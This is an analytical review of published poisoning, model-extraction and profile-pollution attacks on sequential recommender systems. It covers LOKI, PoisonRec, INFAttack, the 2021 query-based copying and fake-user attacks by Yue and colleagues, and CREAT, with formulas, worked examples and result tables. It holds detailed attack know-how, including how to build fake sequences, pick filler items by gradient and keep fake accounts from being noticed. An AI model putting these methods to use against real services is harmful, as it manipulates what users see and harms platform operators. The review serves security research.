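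According to the abstract, the experiments covered two datasets and four recommenders, but the conference paper contains results for only one dataset and two recommenders. The wider results are in the journal version. *LOKI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attack outperformed existing methods on multiple datasets and against four recommenders. It also discusses which users and items are most vulnerable and tests whether anomaly detection can reduce the damage. The conference paper compared only the lengths of sequences before and after the attack and concluded that operators wouldn't notice. The anomaly detection test is a better check on stealth, because sequences of ordinary length can still contain very odd combinations of items.

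### Learning from the victim itself

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) also treats the writing of fake sequences as a Markov decision process, but it doesn't use a simulator. Its agent injects sequences into the victim recommender and learns from the victim's response. The agent needs very little prior knowledge because the reward already reflects whatever the victim has learned.

PoisonRec also handles the large catalogue differently from LOKI, whose agent picks a group and gets a random item from that group. PoisonRec's agent can choose a particular item, using what Song and colleagues call a Biased Complete Binary Tree. Each item sits at the end of a branch, and the agent reaches it through a series of choices between two branches. A catalogue of 12,101 items needs at most 14 such choices, compared with a single choice among 12,101 options.

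Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on four datasets and eight widely used recommenders, including a recurrent network, and report good attack performance on various systems. Their tests cover a much broader set of victims than LOKI's conference paper and avoid the question of whether a simulator resembles the victim.

Attacks based on reinforcement learning have difficulty getting enough feedback. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a review from 2024, lists low data efficiency and unstable learning among their problems. It also describes a later attack, CopyAttack, in which the attacker uses "spy users" to see whether the fake data worked. Such accounts can provide the feedback, but they can't make it arrive sooner. In an offline experiment the researcher can update the victim after every attempt, but on a site that retrains once a day, 1,000 attempts would take almost three years. Zhang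 and colleagues built the simulator for this reason.

### Do influence functions work on deep networks?

In 2021, Yue and colleagues objected that LOKI requires the attacker to have the complete interaction data, and that it is "infeasible" against recurrent networks and transformers because calculating the Hessian requires too much computation, even with tricks to speed it up. They made both objections in a discussion of earlier work and gave no running times there.

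The objection about data is correct, and Zhang and colleagues themselves list full access to the data as an assumption. Yue and colleagues replace the data with a surrogate learned from queries. The objection about deep networks is weaker, partly because LOKI computes Hessians only for its stand-ins, not for the victim. An attacker could build the simulator entirely from shallow models and use the resulting sequences against a transformer. LOKI's conference experiments don't show whether those sequences would transfer well enough to work, because neither victim was deep.

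The amount of computation also depends on the order of the multiplication. LOKI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, first approximates H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂) for a fake example, so it must repeat this lengthy approximation for each new one. Because H is symmetric, the attacker can instead calculate H⁻¹∇f, which doesn't depend on the fake data, and reuse it for every fake example. Each fake example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product. Several target users and items add little computation, because the attacker can average their gradients before calculating H⁻¹∇f.

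Evidence from deep models came in 2024. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, presented INFAttack and tested it on NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker, a relative of BERT4Rec that adds convolutional layers to pick up local patterns. INFAttack adds items to the end of real users' histories (profile pollution) and does so before training, so it changes the model's weights just as fake users would. For a history x and an altered version x′, the estimated influence is

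−∇L_atk(θ̂)ᵀ · (H + λI)⁻¹ · [∇L(x′; θ̂) − ∇L(x; θ̂)]

The bracket is a difference because the altered history replaces the original instead of joining it. L_atk is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend the target, so the attacker wants a negative influence. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and λ is a small positive number that Du and colleagues call the damping term.

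LOKI's formula has no damping term. The original influence function assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around θ̂. The loss of a sequential neural network usually doesn't, so H may have no usable inverse. Adding a damping term λI makes H invertible but introduces some distortion. Du and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the attack was usually strongest at 0.005 or 0.01 and weaker at lower or higher values.

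To approximate the inverse they repeat a simple step. Write H̃ for H + λI, start with the identity matrix as the estimate, and replace it again and again with

new estimate = I + (I − H̃) · old estimate

If H̃ were the number 0.5, the estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the inverse, 2. At each step, Du and colleagues use one randomly chosen user's Hessian instead of the average over all users. They run the process several times and average the results.

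INFAttack then tries every item in the catalogue at the end of each user's history and keeps the one with the largest estimated influence. Oddly, the published rule selects the largest absolute value, which could also pick an item that makes the target less likely to appear. On Amazon Beauty, in the same version that Zhang and colleagues used, Du and colleagues added one item per user. The table gives the average Recall@10 of 15 randomly chosen target items:

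| Model | No attack | Random and target items added | Items chosen by gradient | INFAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.126 | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.372 |
| SASRec | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.325 | 0.432 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Locker | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.250 | 0.258 |

The values without an attack are close to the 0.1 that an average item reaches against 100 sampled competitors, and far above the full-catalogue average of 10/12,101, or 0.0008. Du and colleagues therefore probably ranked each target against a small sample of items, so their scores can't be compared with LOKI's 0.055.

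Comparisons within the table are safer, and in those the influence estimates clearly help. When Du and colleagues chose the added items at random but kept the rest of the method, SASRec's score on Beauty dropped from 0.432 to 0.135. The same comparison is unreliable for Locker, because its INFAttack scores on three datasets are identical to BERT4Rec's and contradict the paper's main results.

Most of the benefit went to items that were already popular. For the most popular fifth of Beauty items, the attack raised NDCG@10 on SASRec from 0.246 to 0.998. For the least popular fifth, NDCG@10 rose only from 0.007 to 0.011. The attack also reduced SASRec's accuracy on Beauty. HR@10 for the items users actually chose fell from 0.265 to 0.229.

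INFAttack is harder to carry out in practice than LOKI. The attacker needs the full training data and the victim's model, and must alter every user's history. On the Beauty dataset, that means compromising 22,363 accounts, whereas LOKI needed at most 671 fake accounts.

However, it does answer much of the objection about computation. Trying every item for every user on Beauty means scoring about 271 million altered histories. An agent like LOKI's would need only 1.5 million estimates per stand-in to run 100,000 practice sequences of 15 steps. The amount of computation alone therefore doesn't rule out deep networks in the simulator, at least on datasets of this size. But Du and colleagues report no running times, and they leave more efficient estimation to future work. They also didn't combine influence estimates with a learning agent or with fake users, so their experiments don't test a version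 of LOKI with deep stand-ins.

The accuracy of INFAttack's influence calculation may be the more serious problem. In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise the calculation as complex and less accurate in deeper models. Their own attack, CREAT, returns to reinforcement learning. It starts from a real user's history and picks positions, one at a time, where the target will replace an existing item. The rewards come from distances between vectors that the surrogate already produces, such as the distance between the target and the items around it. Calculating these rewards requires no Hessian, but they don't directly estimate what the retrained model will recommend.

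## Copying a recommender through its ranked lists, 2021

LOKI trains its stand-in recommenders on the victim's complete log, which few outsiders could obtain. In 2021, Yue and colleagues built a stand-in without any of that data. They sent made-up histories to the victim, saved the ranked lists it returned, and trained their own model to produce the same lists. Researchers had already copied image and text classifiers this way, but Yue and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt on a recommender. They wanted to use the copy to design attacks, including poisoning with fake users.

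A recommender is awkward to copy because its inputs are item numbers that mean nothing on another site. Someone copying a text classifier can send it sentences from Wikipedia, but a log from one shop is useless for querying another shop's model. A recommender's output is also less informative, because many classifiers return a probability for each class, whereas a ranked list gives only the order of the items.

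The attacker therefore knows little beyond the catalogue's item numbers, the top 100 items the victim model recommends for each submitted history and, in the basic setting, the victim model's architecture.

### Building a history from the victim's answers

The attacker builds each made-up history one item at a time:

1. Pick an item at random from the catalogue, say a phone case, and ask the victim what it would recommend to someone whose whole history is that case.
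2. Save the list of 100 items and draw one of them at random, say a charger in 37th place.
3. Submit the history [phone case, charger], save the new list and draw the next item from it.
4. Continue until the history is long enough, then start again from another random item.

Yue and colleagues stopped each history at 200 items for MovieLens-1M and at 50 for Steam and Amazon Beauty, the same limits they set for the victim model's input. They call the method autoregressive because an item from each ranked list becomes part of the next query. The attacker draws that item at random, since always taking the top one would make every history that began with the same item identical.

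The baseline was random querying, in which the attacker fills the history with items drawn from the whole catalogue and ignores the recommendations. The attacker still saves a list after every item, so both methods collect the same number of lists.

### Why the answers resemble the training data

The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

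A next-item model learns to estimate the probability of each item after the first, given the items before it. If an attacker could draw each item with exactly the model's probabilities, the resulting histories would follow the patterns the model had learned from the log, such as chargers following phones. A language model produces text that resembles its training text for the same reason. The argument fits BERT4Rec less well because that model learns by predicting hidden items in the middle of a history, but it also returns a next-item list when queried.

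The attacker can only approximate this. Without p(x₁), the attacker has to draw the first item from anywhere in the catalogue, and then gives all 100 items on each list the same chance because the other probabilities are also unknown. If half of all phone buyers buy a case next, a case follows a phone only about once in a hundred times in the attacker's histories. Even so, drawing from the list rules out nearly everything irrelevant, since 100 items are less than 0.2% of the Beauty catalogue. Yue and colleagues also tried favouring items nearer the top, and the results were similar.

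They plotted the made-up data beside the real data and found that the autoregressive histories looked much more like real ones than the random histories did. Two later studies found important differences between autoregressive and real histories. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that autoregressive histories lean heavily towards popular items and repeat themselves, sometimes containing little more than a single item. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) found that after about 50 rounds, the lists NARM returned on Beauty contained almost nothing it hadn't already recommended.

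Zhao, Jing and colleagues also measured how much each kind of history differed from the real data. Their averages suggest that autoregressive histories match the real frequencies of single items worse than random histories do, but match the frequencies of adjacent pairs somewhat better. The attacker therefore mainly recovers a rough idea of which items follow which.

### Training the copy

The attacker now has many histories, each with the victim's list after every item, and trains the surrogate to rank items in the same order. Let s₁ to s_k be the scores that the surrogate gives to the k items on one list, in the victim's order. Let n₁ to n_k be its scores for k other items drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss is

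L = 1/(k − 1) · Σ max(0, s_{i+1} − s_i + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ max(0, n_i − s_i + λ₂)

where i runs from 1 to k − 1 in the left-hand sum and from 1 to k in the right-hand one. The left-hand sum compares neighbours on the list and adds a penalty unless the higher item leads the lower one by at least λ₁. The right-hand sum adds a penalty unless each listed item leads its random competitor by at least λ₂.

Suppose the victim's list has three items: a phone case, a charger and earphones. The surrogate gives them scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, so it has the first two the wrong way round. The random competitors are a garden hose at 0.2, a kettle at 1.1 and a lamp at 0.8. Yue and colleagues set both margins to 0.5 on Beauty, which gives:

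| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Case above charger | 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Charger above earphones | 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.5 = −0.8 | 0 |
| Case above hose | 0.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −1.3 | 0 |
| Charger above kettle | 1.1 − 2.3 + 0.5 = −0.7 | 0 |
| Earphones above lamp | 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 | 0.3 |

The neighbour penalties average 0.8/2 = 0.4 and the competitor penalties average 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the loss is 0.5. Training raises the case's score, lowers the charger's, and widens the gap between the earphones and the lamp. The loss would be zero if the case's score reached 2.6, the charger's fell to 2.1 and the earphones' rose to 1.3.

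The right-hand sum trains the surrogate to find the right group of items, so that it doesn't rank the lamp above the three, and the left-hand sum trains it to put those three in the right order.

The loss can't recover how far apart the victim's scores are. It requires the same minimum gap between 1st and 2nd place as between 99th and 100th, even if the victim scored the first pair far apart and the second nearly equally. With a margin of 0.5, a surrogate that fully satisfied the loss on a list of 100 items would score the top item at least 49.5 points above the bottom one. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the victim's lists quite well while having very different scores. This matters to an attacker who uses the surrogate's scores and gradients to design fake sequences.

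### How close the copies came

Agreement@K is the share of the victim's top K items that also appear in the surrogate's top K. If the two top tens have seven items in common, Agreement@10 is 0.7, whatever order the seven are in. Agreement@1 is the share of cases in which both models rank the same item first.

Yue and colleagues generated 5,000 histories for each test and gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim. Recall@10 here measures how well each model predicts real users' next items.

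| Dataset and model | Victim's Recall@10 | Copy's Recall@10, autoregressive | Agreement@10, random | Agreement@10, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.605 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.488 | 0.593 |
| Steam, NARM | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.556 | 0.702 |
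| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.518 | 0.380 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.043 | 0.291 |

Autoregressive queries produced an average Agreement@10 of 0.574, compared with 0.452 for random queries. The best copy, of NARM on MovieLens-1M, matched about 7.5 of the victim's top ten films on average. The difference was sometimes much larger for Agreement@1, which rose from 0.199 with random queries to 0.708 with autoregressive ones for BERT4Rec on Steam.

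These overlaps are substantial, since two unrelated top-ten lists from the 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M would share about 0.3% of their items. The overlaps also seem to come from rankings of the whole catalogue. If Yue and colleagues had compared the models on only the 101 candidates they used for Recall@10, even unrelated rankings would have scored about 0.1, and one of the copies in the table scored well below that.

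Yue and colleagues also report that the copies kept about 94.5% of the victims' Recall@10. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the figure appears to cover both kinds of query, and random queries did no worse than autoregressive ones. Averaged over the nine cases, Recall@10 was 0.724 for the victims, 0.683 for the autoregressive copies and 0.686 for the random ones. The copy of SASRec on Beauty predicted real purchases slightly better than its victim did, although the two models shared barely a third of their top tens.

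Part of the reason is that ranking one correct item against 100 random ones is an easy test that many different models can pass. Yue and colleagues add that even when a history is random, the victim recommends items that fit the last one in it. If the history ends in a phone case, the victim's list will contain things that go with phone cases, and the surrogate can learn that link. Random queries could therefore be enough for someone who only wants a working recommender for free. For an attacker who needs to predict the victim's own lists, agreement between those lists and the surrogate's is a more relevant measure.

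### The trouble with Beauty

NARM on Beauty is the only case in the table where random queries give higher agreement than autoregressive ones, 0.511 to 0.425. Beauty has 54,542 items, far more than the other two datasets. With 5,000 histories of 50 items, random querying makes 250,000 draws and should cover about 99% of the catalogue. Autoregressive querying starts from at most 5,000 different items, or 9%, and reaches others only if the victim recommends them, so the surrogate learns little about items that never appear.

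Later attempts to rerun the method suggest that the exception may be wider than one model. Each cell gives Agreement@10 on Beauty for random queries, then for autoregressive ones, with matching architectures:

| Study | Histories | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.511 / 0.425 | 0.213 / 0.357 | 0.043 / 0.291 |
| Zhao, Jing and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.626 / 0.321 | 0.641 / 0.597 | 0.701 / 0.244 |
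| Wang, Su and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.326 / 0.364 | 0.036 / 0.125 | not tested |

Zhao, Jing and colleagues, using 5,000 histories, found random queries better for all three models, while Wang, Su and colleagues, using 1,000, found them worse for both models they tried. Coverage could explain this too, because 1,000 random histories would reach only about 60% of the catalogue. But it can't explain why the random copy of BERT4Rec scored 0.043 in one study and 0.701 in another with the same dataset, architecture and number of histories. Some difference in training or implementation must have a large effect, and until someone identifies it, the Beauty figures are a poor basis for choosing between the two methods. Results on Steam, which has 13,046 items, are more consistent. Autoregressive queries did better there for every model in all three studies when the architectures matched.

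Yue and colleagues suspected that models trained on Beauty were hard to copy because the dataset is sparse, with fewer than nine interactions per user. To test this, they filtered the data until every remaining user and item had at least k interactions, then attacked models trained on it. As k rose from 5 to 8, Agreement@10 rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. For NARM, it rose from 0.559 to 0.726 at k = 7, then fell to 0.690 at k = 8.

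The filtering makes the data denser, but it also removes most of the catalogue. In the LOKI experiments, Beauty had only 12,101 items after filtering with a minimum of five interactions. The same 5,000 histories then cover each item far more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of denser data from that of a smaller catalogue. Both would help an attacker, but while more queries might make up for a large catalogue, they can't add patterns that the victim never learned.

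### When the architecture is unknown

An attacker usually won't know which architecture a site runs, so Yue and colleagues also used each architecture to copy the others. NARM made the best surrogate, with an average Agreement@10 of 0.597 across victims and datasets. SASRec averaged 0.548 and BERT4Rec 0.471. NARM averaged 0.631 when copying another NARM, so an attacker who always used NARM would have lost little agreement on average.

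That advice may hold only for an attacker with plenty of queries. When Wang, Su and colleagues reran the autoregressive method with 1,000 histories, a NARM surrogate was much worse than a SASRec surrogate at copying SASRec. The NARM surrogate's Agreement@10 was 0.354 on MovieLens-1M and 0.187 on Steam, compared with 0.502 on both for the SASRec surrogate. Zhao, Jing and colleagues, whose extraction method uses a language model to choose the items, also got their best copies when the architectures matched. Keeping its architecture secret therefore gives a site some protection, though how much depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

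### What 5,000 queries really cost

Yue and colleagues' budget of 5,000 counts whole histories, not requests, so it allows about a million requests on MovieLens-1M and about 250,000 on Steam or Beauty. The attacker must send the requests within each history one at a time, because each returned list supplies the next item.

The public code, released as *RecSys-Model-Extraction-Attack*, also measures the budget in sequences. Its script *distill.py* prompts for a "number of seqs budget", then starts the autoregressive routine with that value as the number of sequences to generate. The figure of one list per step comes from the paper's procedure. The script also supports the claim that the attack needs no training data, since it discards the training and validation data and keeps only the test data, presumably to score the copy. It loads the victim from a file on the same computer, so the experiment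 involves no rate limits or slow connections.

At one request a second, a million requests would take more than eleven days. An attacker could run many histories at once, but each history would still need about 200 requests, made one after another. If the budget of 5,000 meant individual requests, it would cover only 25 full histories on MovieLens-1M, or 100 on Steam or Beauty. None of these studies reports copies made from so few histories. The smallest budget Wang, Su and colleagues tried was 500 histories.

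The attacker's 5,000 made-up histories for MovieLens-1M contain a million items, about as many as the real log, and the saved lists contain 100 million ranked entries. The made-up histories are about 70% as large as the log on Beauty and about 6% as large on Steam. The Steam copies still agreed with their victims nearly as well as the MovieLens copies did, or better, after far fewer requests.

Yue and colleagues varied the query budget on all three datasets and found that the copies improved quickly at first, then only marginally. Comparing their results with the rerun by Wang, Su and colleagues gives a rough idea of the scale, although each study trained its own victim models. Between 1,000 and 5,000 histories, Agreement@10 on MovieLens-1M rises from 0.689 to 0.747 for NARM and from 0.502 to 0.662 for SASRec. An attacker copying NARM might reasonably stop at 1,000 histories, which still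 means about 200,000 requests.

The copy also came closer to the victim as the list grew from 10 to 200 items when Zhao, Jing and colleagues attacked NARM on Beauty with their own extraction method. Few shoppers look at 100 recommendations, so a site could easily show fewer.

Yue and colleagues argue that autoregressive queries are hard to detect because they resemble normal browsing, but they didn't test this against a detector. Zhang and Chen (2024) agree in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* that real behaviour is too irregular for a site to define an abnormal history confidently. The volume and length of the queries may be easier to notice than their content. A 200-item history is unremarkable on MovieLens-1M, where users average more than 160 ratings, but a 50-item history on Beauty is more than five times the average.

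How many accounts the attacker needs depends on the interface. If a public service accepts any history as input, one account is enough to send all the requests. If the attacker has to click through the site instead, each history must start empty, as it does in an anonymous session. The released code can load Yoochoose, a log of such sessions, but the paper reports no results on it. On a site with permanent accounts and no way to clear a history, copying the recommender would take 5,000 accounts, compared with the 60 used in the poisoning experiments that followed on MovieLens-1M. Every click would also enter the log from which the operator trains the next model.

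## Fake users designed on the copied model, 2021

With a local copy of the victim model, Yue and colleagues could create fake users without seeing any real histories. They built each fake sequence around the items they wanted to promote and used the copy to choose the items in between. They then retrained the real victim on a log with one fake user for every hundred real ones. The attack worked well on Amazon Beauty but only slightly on MovieLens-1M and Steam.

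### A target in every other place

Each fake sequence alternates the target with filler items. If the target is a brand of earphones, a sequence might run [earphones, kettle, earphones, garden hose, earphones, lamp, …]. The alternation comes from the older co-visit attacks, which paired the target with items that had plenty of visitors. Yue and colleagues instead look for fillers that seem least likely to lead to the target, and they find them with the surrogate's gradients:

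1. Start the sequence with the target.
2. Add a random item from the catalogue as a provisional filler.
3. Ask how the surrogate's loss, with the target as the correct next item, would change with each number in the filler's vector. This is the gradient.
4. Move the vector one step in the direction that makes the target more likely.
5. Compare the result with the vector of every item in the catalogue, list the ten least similar items, and replace the provisional filler with one of them at random.
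6. Add the target again and return to step 2 until the sequence is long enough.

Step 4 borrows a technique for fooling image classifiers, the targeted fast gradient sign method. If e is the filler's vector and ∇ the gradient, the new vector is

e′ = e − ε · sign(∇)

where ε is the step size, which Yue and colleagues set to 1. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the provisional filler is (0.3, −0.2) and the gradient is (−0.04, 0.01). Then e′ is (1.3, −1.2). It describes an imaginary item after which the surrogate would be more inclined to recommend earphones. A phone at (1, −1) points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, while a garden hose at (−1, 0.5) points nearly the opposite way, at −0.96. The attacker takes the hose.

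That choice can help the attacker even though people who buy hoses rarely want earphones. The fake sequences become training examples, and real customers already supply plenty in which earphones follow phones. When earphones also follow a hose, a kettle and a lamp, the examples have little in common except the item the model must predict. The simplest way for training to fit them all is to raise the earphones' score whatever came before. Because the model uses the same weights for every history, some of that increase should carry over to real customers who have never bought a hose.

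Alternating the target with other items also gives many training examples per fake user. In a 50-item sequence, the target fills the 25 odd-numbered places. A left-to-right model gets 24 examples with the target as the item to predict, since nothing precedes the first one. A 200-item sequence gives 99. The published procedure adds items in pairs after the opening target, so following it literally for the shorter sequence would produce 51 items and 25 examples instead of 50 and 24. BERT4Rec learns by predicting masked items instead. In the Beauty experiments it masked 60% of each history, which would hide about 15 of the 25 targets on each pass through the data.

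If a sequence starts with the target, every later history already contains the earphones, so the model may partly learn that people who own them buy them again, which doesn't help reach new customers. Yue and colleagues promoted 25 items at once and drew one at random for each target position, which reduces this problem. About 15 of the 24 examples in a 50-item sequence would then lead to a target that isn't yet in the history, but only about 24 of the 99 in a 200-item sequence would.

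### The results on three datasets

The 25 targets included popular items (the most frequent fifth of the catalogue), rare items (the least frequent fifth) and middling items (the rest). Yue and colleagues retrained each victim once on the poisoned log, then ranked each target against 100 random items for every real user. They used a group of targets to save retraining time and avoid large numbers of near-identical fake users.

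These are the NDCG@10 scores of the targets before and after poisoning, averaged over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec:

| Dataset | Popular items | Middling items | Rare items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.207 → 0.256 | 0.036 → 0.056 | 0.007 → 0.022 |
| Steam | 0.317 → 0.341 | 0.011 → 0.020 | 0.000 → 0.004 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.256 → 0.422 | 0.027 → 0.220 | 0.004 → 0.119 |

The mean over all the Beauty targets rose from 0.066 to 0.240. If the three groups are weighted by their shares of the catalogue, the mean rose from about 0.064 to 0.089 on MovieLens and from 0.070 to only 0.081 on Steam.

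A model that ordered the 101 candidates at random would score 0.045. Rare films on MovieLens and moderately popular and rare games on Steam still scored below that after the attack, so most users would have seen them less often than by chance. Even the Beauty scores might be far lower if the model ranked the full catalogue.

Yue and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which were 30.8% for popular items, more than 300% for middling ones and more than 1,000% for rare ones. They conclude that poisoning is more helpful for less popular items. The percentages are correct, but the baselines for rare items are tiny, and the absolute gains were largest for popular items and smallest for rare ones. Averaged over all three datasets, popular items rose from 0.260 to 0.340, middling ones from 0.024 to 0.099 and rare ones from 0.004 to 0.048.

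Most of the effect also comes from the Beauty dataset. Without it, the relative gains shrink to about 14% for popular items, 64% for moderately popular ones and 250% for rare ones.

The attack's effect also varied by victim model. SASRec was the most affected on Beauty, where its score for rare products rose from 0.009 to 0.235, while BERT4Rec's rose from 0.002 to 0.036. At the other extreme, NARM's score for popular films on MovieLens moved from 0.202 to 0.205, a change too small to distinguish from noise with a single retraining.

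### Whether a better copy would have helped

To measure how much the imperfect copy weakened the attack, Yue and colleagues repeated it with the victim model itself instead of the surrogate. The poisoning results were comparable, suggesting that the method of generating sequences may be the bottleneck and that closer agreement between copy and victim would help little.

The design of the attack makes this plausible. The surrogate only chooses fillers, while the alternation, which supplies all the examples, needs no model. The choice of filler may not matter much either. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one item from many, a training example pushes up the target's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives the target. If earphones have a 20% chance of following a phone, that factor is 0.8. If they have a 1 in 54,542 chance of following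 a random Beauty product, it is 0.99998, and no other filler could raise it by more than about 0.00002. An unlikely filler could still help by moving the target's vector in a more useful direction.

The experiments included an attack that alternates the target items with random ones. Yue and colleagues report that their gradient-chosen fillers did better, and say they enhanced an advantage that alternation already had. The size of the improvement over random items limits how much any surrogate could contribute to this attack.

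Timing is another reason the victim's weights would be of little help. The gradients describe the model before the attack, and the operator then trains a new one on different data. LOKI's influence functions are at least meant to estimate that change. Yue and colleagues tested a simple reinforcement learning agent as a baseline, and it sometimes made the targets' scores worse. They suggest that it used the targets less often than the alternating attacks did, and that the retrained weights didn't depend on its fake sequences in a way it could learn from. That agent's reward came from the targets' current ranks, so its failure is weak evidence against LOKI.

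The result therefore applies to only one way of using a copied model. An attack that used the copy to simulate retraining might gain much more from a close match between the copy and the original.

### One per cent of users, nearly 6% of the data

The budget of 1% counts accounts. Yue and colleagues set the length of their generated sequences to 200 items on MovieLens and 50 on Steam and Beauty, and give no separate length for the fake users. At those lengths, the fake users supply a much larger share of the interactions on the two sparse datasets:

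| | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Amazon Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users | 60 | 3,345 | 402 |
| Items per fake user | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Items per real user | 166 | 13 | 9 |
| Fake interactions, relative to real ones | 1.2% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Fake appearances of each target | 240 | 3,345 | 402 |
| Real interactions of an average item | 294 | 333 | 7 |

The last two rows help explain why Beauty was so vulnerable. An average Beauty product has about seven real interactions, and the attack gives each target 402 fake ones. On MovieLens, each target gets fewer fake appearances than an average film has real ratings. But the counts can't be the whole explanation, because Steam targets got ten times as many fake appearances as an average game has real interactions, yet their scores hardly moved.

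Longer sequences make the attack more effective but easier to detect. On Beauty, 402 new accounts with 50 items each would stand out, even though the longest real history has 293. An attacker who kept to the Beauty average of nine items would get four target examples per account instead of 24, and would need about 2,400 accounts, or 6% of the real total, to supply the same number of examples.

The contents of the fake histories are more conspicuous than their length. Half of each 200-item history consists of the same 25 target items, so each target appears about four times. Repeated clicks on one item are normal in a browsing log, but people normally rate a film once, and a site that allowed only one rating per film would reject most of the target entries. The filler items are also deliberately out of place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that sequences built purely from gradients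 are easy to detect because they lack the coherence of real behaviour.

Yue and colleagues concede that the alternating pattern looks detectable. They suggest using the target less often, or mixing in noise or histories generated from the victim's own recommendations, but they report no results for these changes. Each would weaken the attack to some degree. For instance, putting the target in every fourth place of a 50-item sequence yields 12 examples instead of 24. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 attack addresses the repetition by making the fake sequences more diverse.

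### Adding items to real histories

The same paper tests profile pollution, an attack that does not involve retraining the model. Yue and colleagues appended ten items to every real user history in MovieLens and two to each one in Steam and Beauty.

The method reverses the filler rule. The attacker puts the target at the end of the history, takes the same gradient step and lists the ten items most similar to the result, such as the phone in the earlier example. The attacker then tries each item on the surrogate and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score. The added items may include the target itself, but not twice in a row.

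The quality of the copy mattered a good deal here. On MovieLens, attacks on NARM designed on the copy were 94.8% as effective as attacks designed on the victim, but this fell to 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty, where the copies were worse. The difference from poisoning makes sense, because the model that receives the polluted history is the same one the copy imitates.

The table compares the two attacks by the targets' mean NDCG@10, with the three popularity groups weighted as before:

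| Dataset | No attack | Poisoning | Profile pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.880 |
| Steam | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.381 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.066 | 0.240 | 0.324 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning promotes items less effectively than pollution overall, partly because it has to promote 25 targets at once and can't be tailored to each user. Poisoning did better in some cases on Beauty. For rare products, it raised NARM's score to 0.086, while pollution left it at 0.001. For products of middling popularity, the score was 0.217 with poisoning and 0.106 with pollution.

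The comparison also favors pollution because every user in that column has a compromised account, whereas poisoning also affects users whose accounts the attacker never touched. If an attacker polluted only 1% of real histories, the average over all users would rise by about 0.008 on MovieLens, 0.003 on Steam and 0.003 on Beauty. Adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones raised it by 0.025, 0.011 and 0.174, respectively. To match poisoning, the attacker would have to compromise about 3% of MovieLens users, 4% of Steam users and two-thirds of Beauty users. Pollution suits an attacker who wants to influence particular people or already has malware on many devices.

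### CREAT and the cost of accounts

Su and colleagues, who presented CREAT at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue instead that poisoning can be impractical on real sites because it needs either large-scale access to accounts or many fake profiles. They propose CREAT as a subtler form of profile pollution.

CREAT's requirements weaken that argument. It poisons the model through compromised accounts, changing real users' histories before the operator trains on them. In the experiments, the attacker controls the histories of 10% of users, which is 604 people on MovieLens-1M and about 2,236 on a filtered version of Beauty. The MovieLens-1M figure is ten times the number of fake users in the 2021 attack. The attacker must also replace past interactions. Malware can add a click to someone's account, but rewriting an old purchase would normally require access to the operator's records.

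What CREAT does economise on is changes. It replaces at most two items per history on MovieLens and one on Beauty, or roughly 0.1% and 1% of all interactions. The rewards that guide its choice of positions pursue three aims:

- **Distance.** The target should go between stretches of history whose vectors are far from its own. This resembles the 2021 preference for unlikely fillers.
- **Variety.** The stretches around the inserted targets should differ from one another. The reward is the logarithm of a determinant, which for two stretches with cosine similarity c is log(1 − c²). It is 0 for unrelated stretches and about −1.7 when c is 0.9.
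- **Consistency.** The altered history should stay close to the original, both as a whole and in its short runs of items.

Training begins with only the first two rewards. A second stage adds a limit on inconsistency, with a penalty that adjusts during training. At each step, the method samples 32 attempts and scores each relative to their average.

Su and colleagues compared CREAT with five other attacks. These are the HR@10 values for middling targets:

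| Dataset and model | No attack | Best other attack | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 0.013 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.260 |
| MovieLens-20M, NARM | 0.022 | 0.221 | 0.304 |
| MovieLens-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.005 | 0.243 | 0.263 |

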